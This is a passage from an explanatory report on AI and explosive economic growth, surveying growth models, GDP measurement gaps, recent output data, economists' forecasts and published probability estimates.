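where n is population growth. The simulation that continues the historical pattern has a Φ of 0.95 and a population growing 1 percent a year, which gives long-run growth of 19 percent. At 0.90 the formula gives 9 percent, at 0.97 it gives 32 percent, and at 1 growth explodes. No historical data could distinguish these values reliably. The economy approaches its long-run rate so slowly, however, that growth in that simulation is still only 2.5 percent in 2075.

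### Gains that GDP would miss

GDP misses most of the value of services that people get free, but past errors of this kind were small. In one estimate that Erdil and Besiroglu cite, counting free online content would have raised US growth by 0.03 percentage points a year between 1995 and 2014. They expect statistical agencies to adapt their measurements to AI, since governments would badly want to know how fast the economy was growing.

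Health may be a larger omission from GDP. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) suggests that treatments for cancer or Alzheimer's disease could matter more to people than any extra growth. Several more decades of healthy life would add much less to GDP than most people would pay for them. If AI's main benefit were better health, a forecast of explosive GDP growth would fail even though AI had changed nearly everyone's life.

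### What output data show so far

World output is still growing at close to its average rate since 1900, with little sign of accelerating. US output grew 2.4 percent in 2025, according to a summary of a forecasting survey in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). Korinek and colleagues find that AI's effects on the labour market have also been fairly small, even though its use has grown rapidly.

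These figures rule out an explosion that has already begun, but they provide little evidence about whether one will begin later. In the tripling-sector example, total growth was still below 5 percent after two years. New technology can even lower measured productivity at first. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (2026) describes a "J-curve", in which companies spend years retraining staff and redesigning their work before output rises. Economists can use this curve to explain away almost any disappointing figure for a few years, so it becomes less convincing the longer the delay.

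### Economists' forecasts

Most economists expect AI to have a modest effect over the next decade. Daron Acemoglu multiplied the share of GDP in tasks that AI can do by the likely savings on those tasks, and found that AI would raise total factor productivity by less than 0.66 percent over ten years. Jones and Tonetti report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel changed some of his assumptions and got about 0.7 percentage points a year. That is about ten times Acemoglu's annual rate, but it would still leave growth in rich countries below 4 percent.

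Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the general public. The median forecast in every group was US growth of 2.5 percent a year, compared with official and private baselines of about 2.0 percent in the medium run and 1.7 percent in the long run. Economists gave a 14 percent chance to a scenario of very rapid progress by 2030, with AI systems surpassing people at many cognitive and physical tasks. Even in that scenario, forecast growth for 2050 was 3.5 percent.

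*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the gap between economists and AI researchers largely to weak links. The survey results fit this explanation, because respondents who imagined extremely capable AI still expected growth far below 30 percent. But these are median forecasts, and a median of 3.5 percent is compatible with a small chance of much faster growth.

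In a paper published by Anthropic's research institute, Korinek and colleagues work out what different assumptions about AI would imply for the United States by 2030, without saying how likely each one is. In the modest scenario, GDP in 2030 is 1.6 percent higher than it would be without AI. It is 8.3 percent higher in the substantial scenario and 32 percent higher in the extreme one. They also asked 10,980 American adults what they expected from AI. When they put the median answers into their model, the result was close to the substantial scenario.

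In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP grows 15 percent a year. That is half the usual 30 percent threshold for explosive growth, but the model leaves out progress in robotics and some of the feedback from AI to research. Korinek and colleagues compare this scenario with models of much faster change, such as GATE, which Erdil and others at Epoch AI built in 2025 to study automation together with investment in AI.

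### Stated probabilities

Researchers who have put a number on explosive growth disagree widely, partly because they answer different questions.

| Forecaster and year | Outcome | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2021 | World growth above 30% a year by 2100 | None | At least 10% |
| Davidson, 2021 | World growth above 30% a year by 2100 | Sufficiently advanced AI | About 30% |
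| Besiroglu, 2023 | Ten times past growth for at least ten years | AI automates most tasks | 65% |
| Clancy, 2023 | Ten times past growth for at least ten years | AI automates most tasks | 10–20% |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023 | Widespread automation, then growth above 30% a year, by 2100 | None | About even |

Besiroglu also gave an 80 percent chance that developers will build AI as general and capable as people this century. Multiplying 80 percent by 65 percent gives 52 percent, close to the even odds in his paper with Erdil. If Clancy accepted the same 80 percent, his overall probability would be between 8 and 16 percent, close to Davidson's minimum. Clancy and Besiroglu therefore disagree mainly about what happens after AI can do most work. These estimates all date from 2023 or earlier, before most of the recent growth in AI capabilities. That growth is a good reason to raise the probability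 of capable AI, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the economy could grow 30 percent a year once such AI exists.
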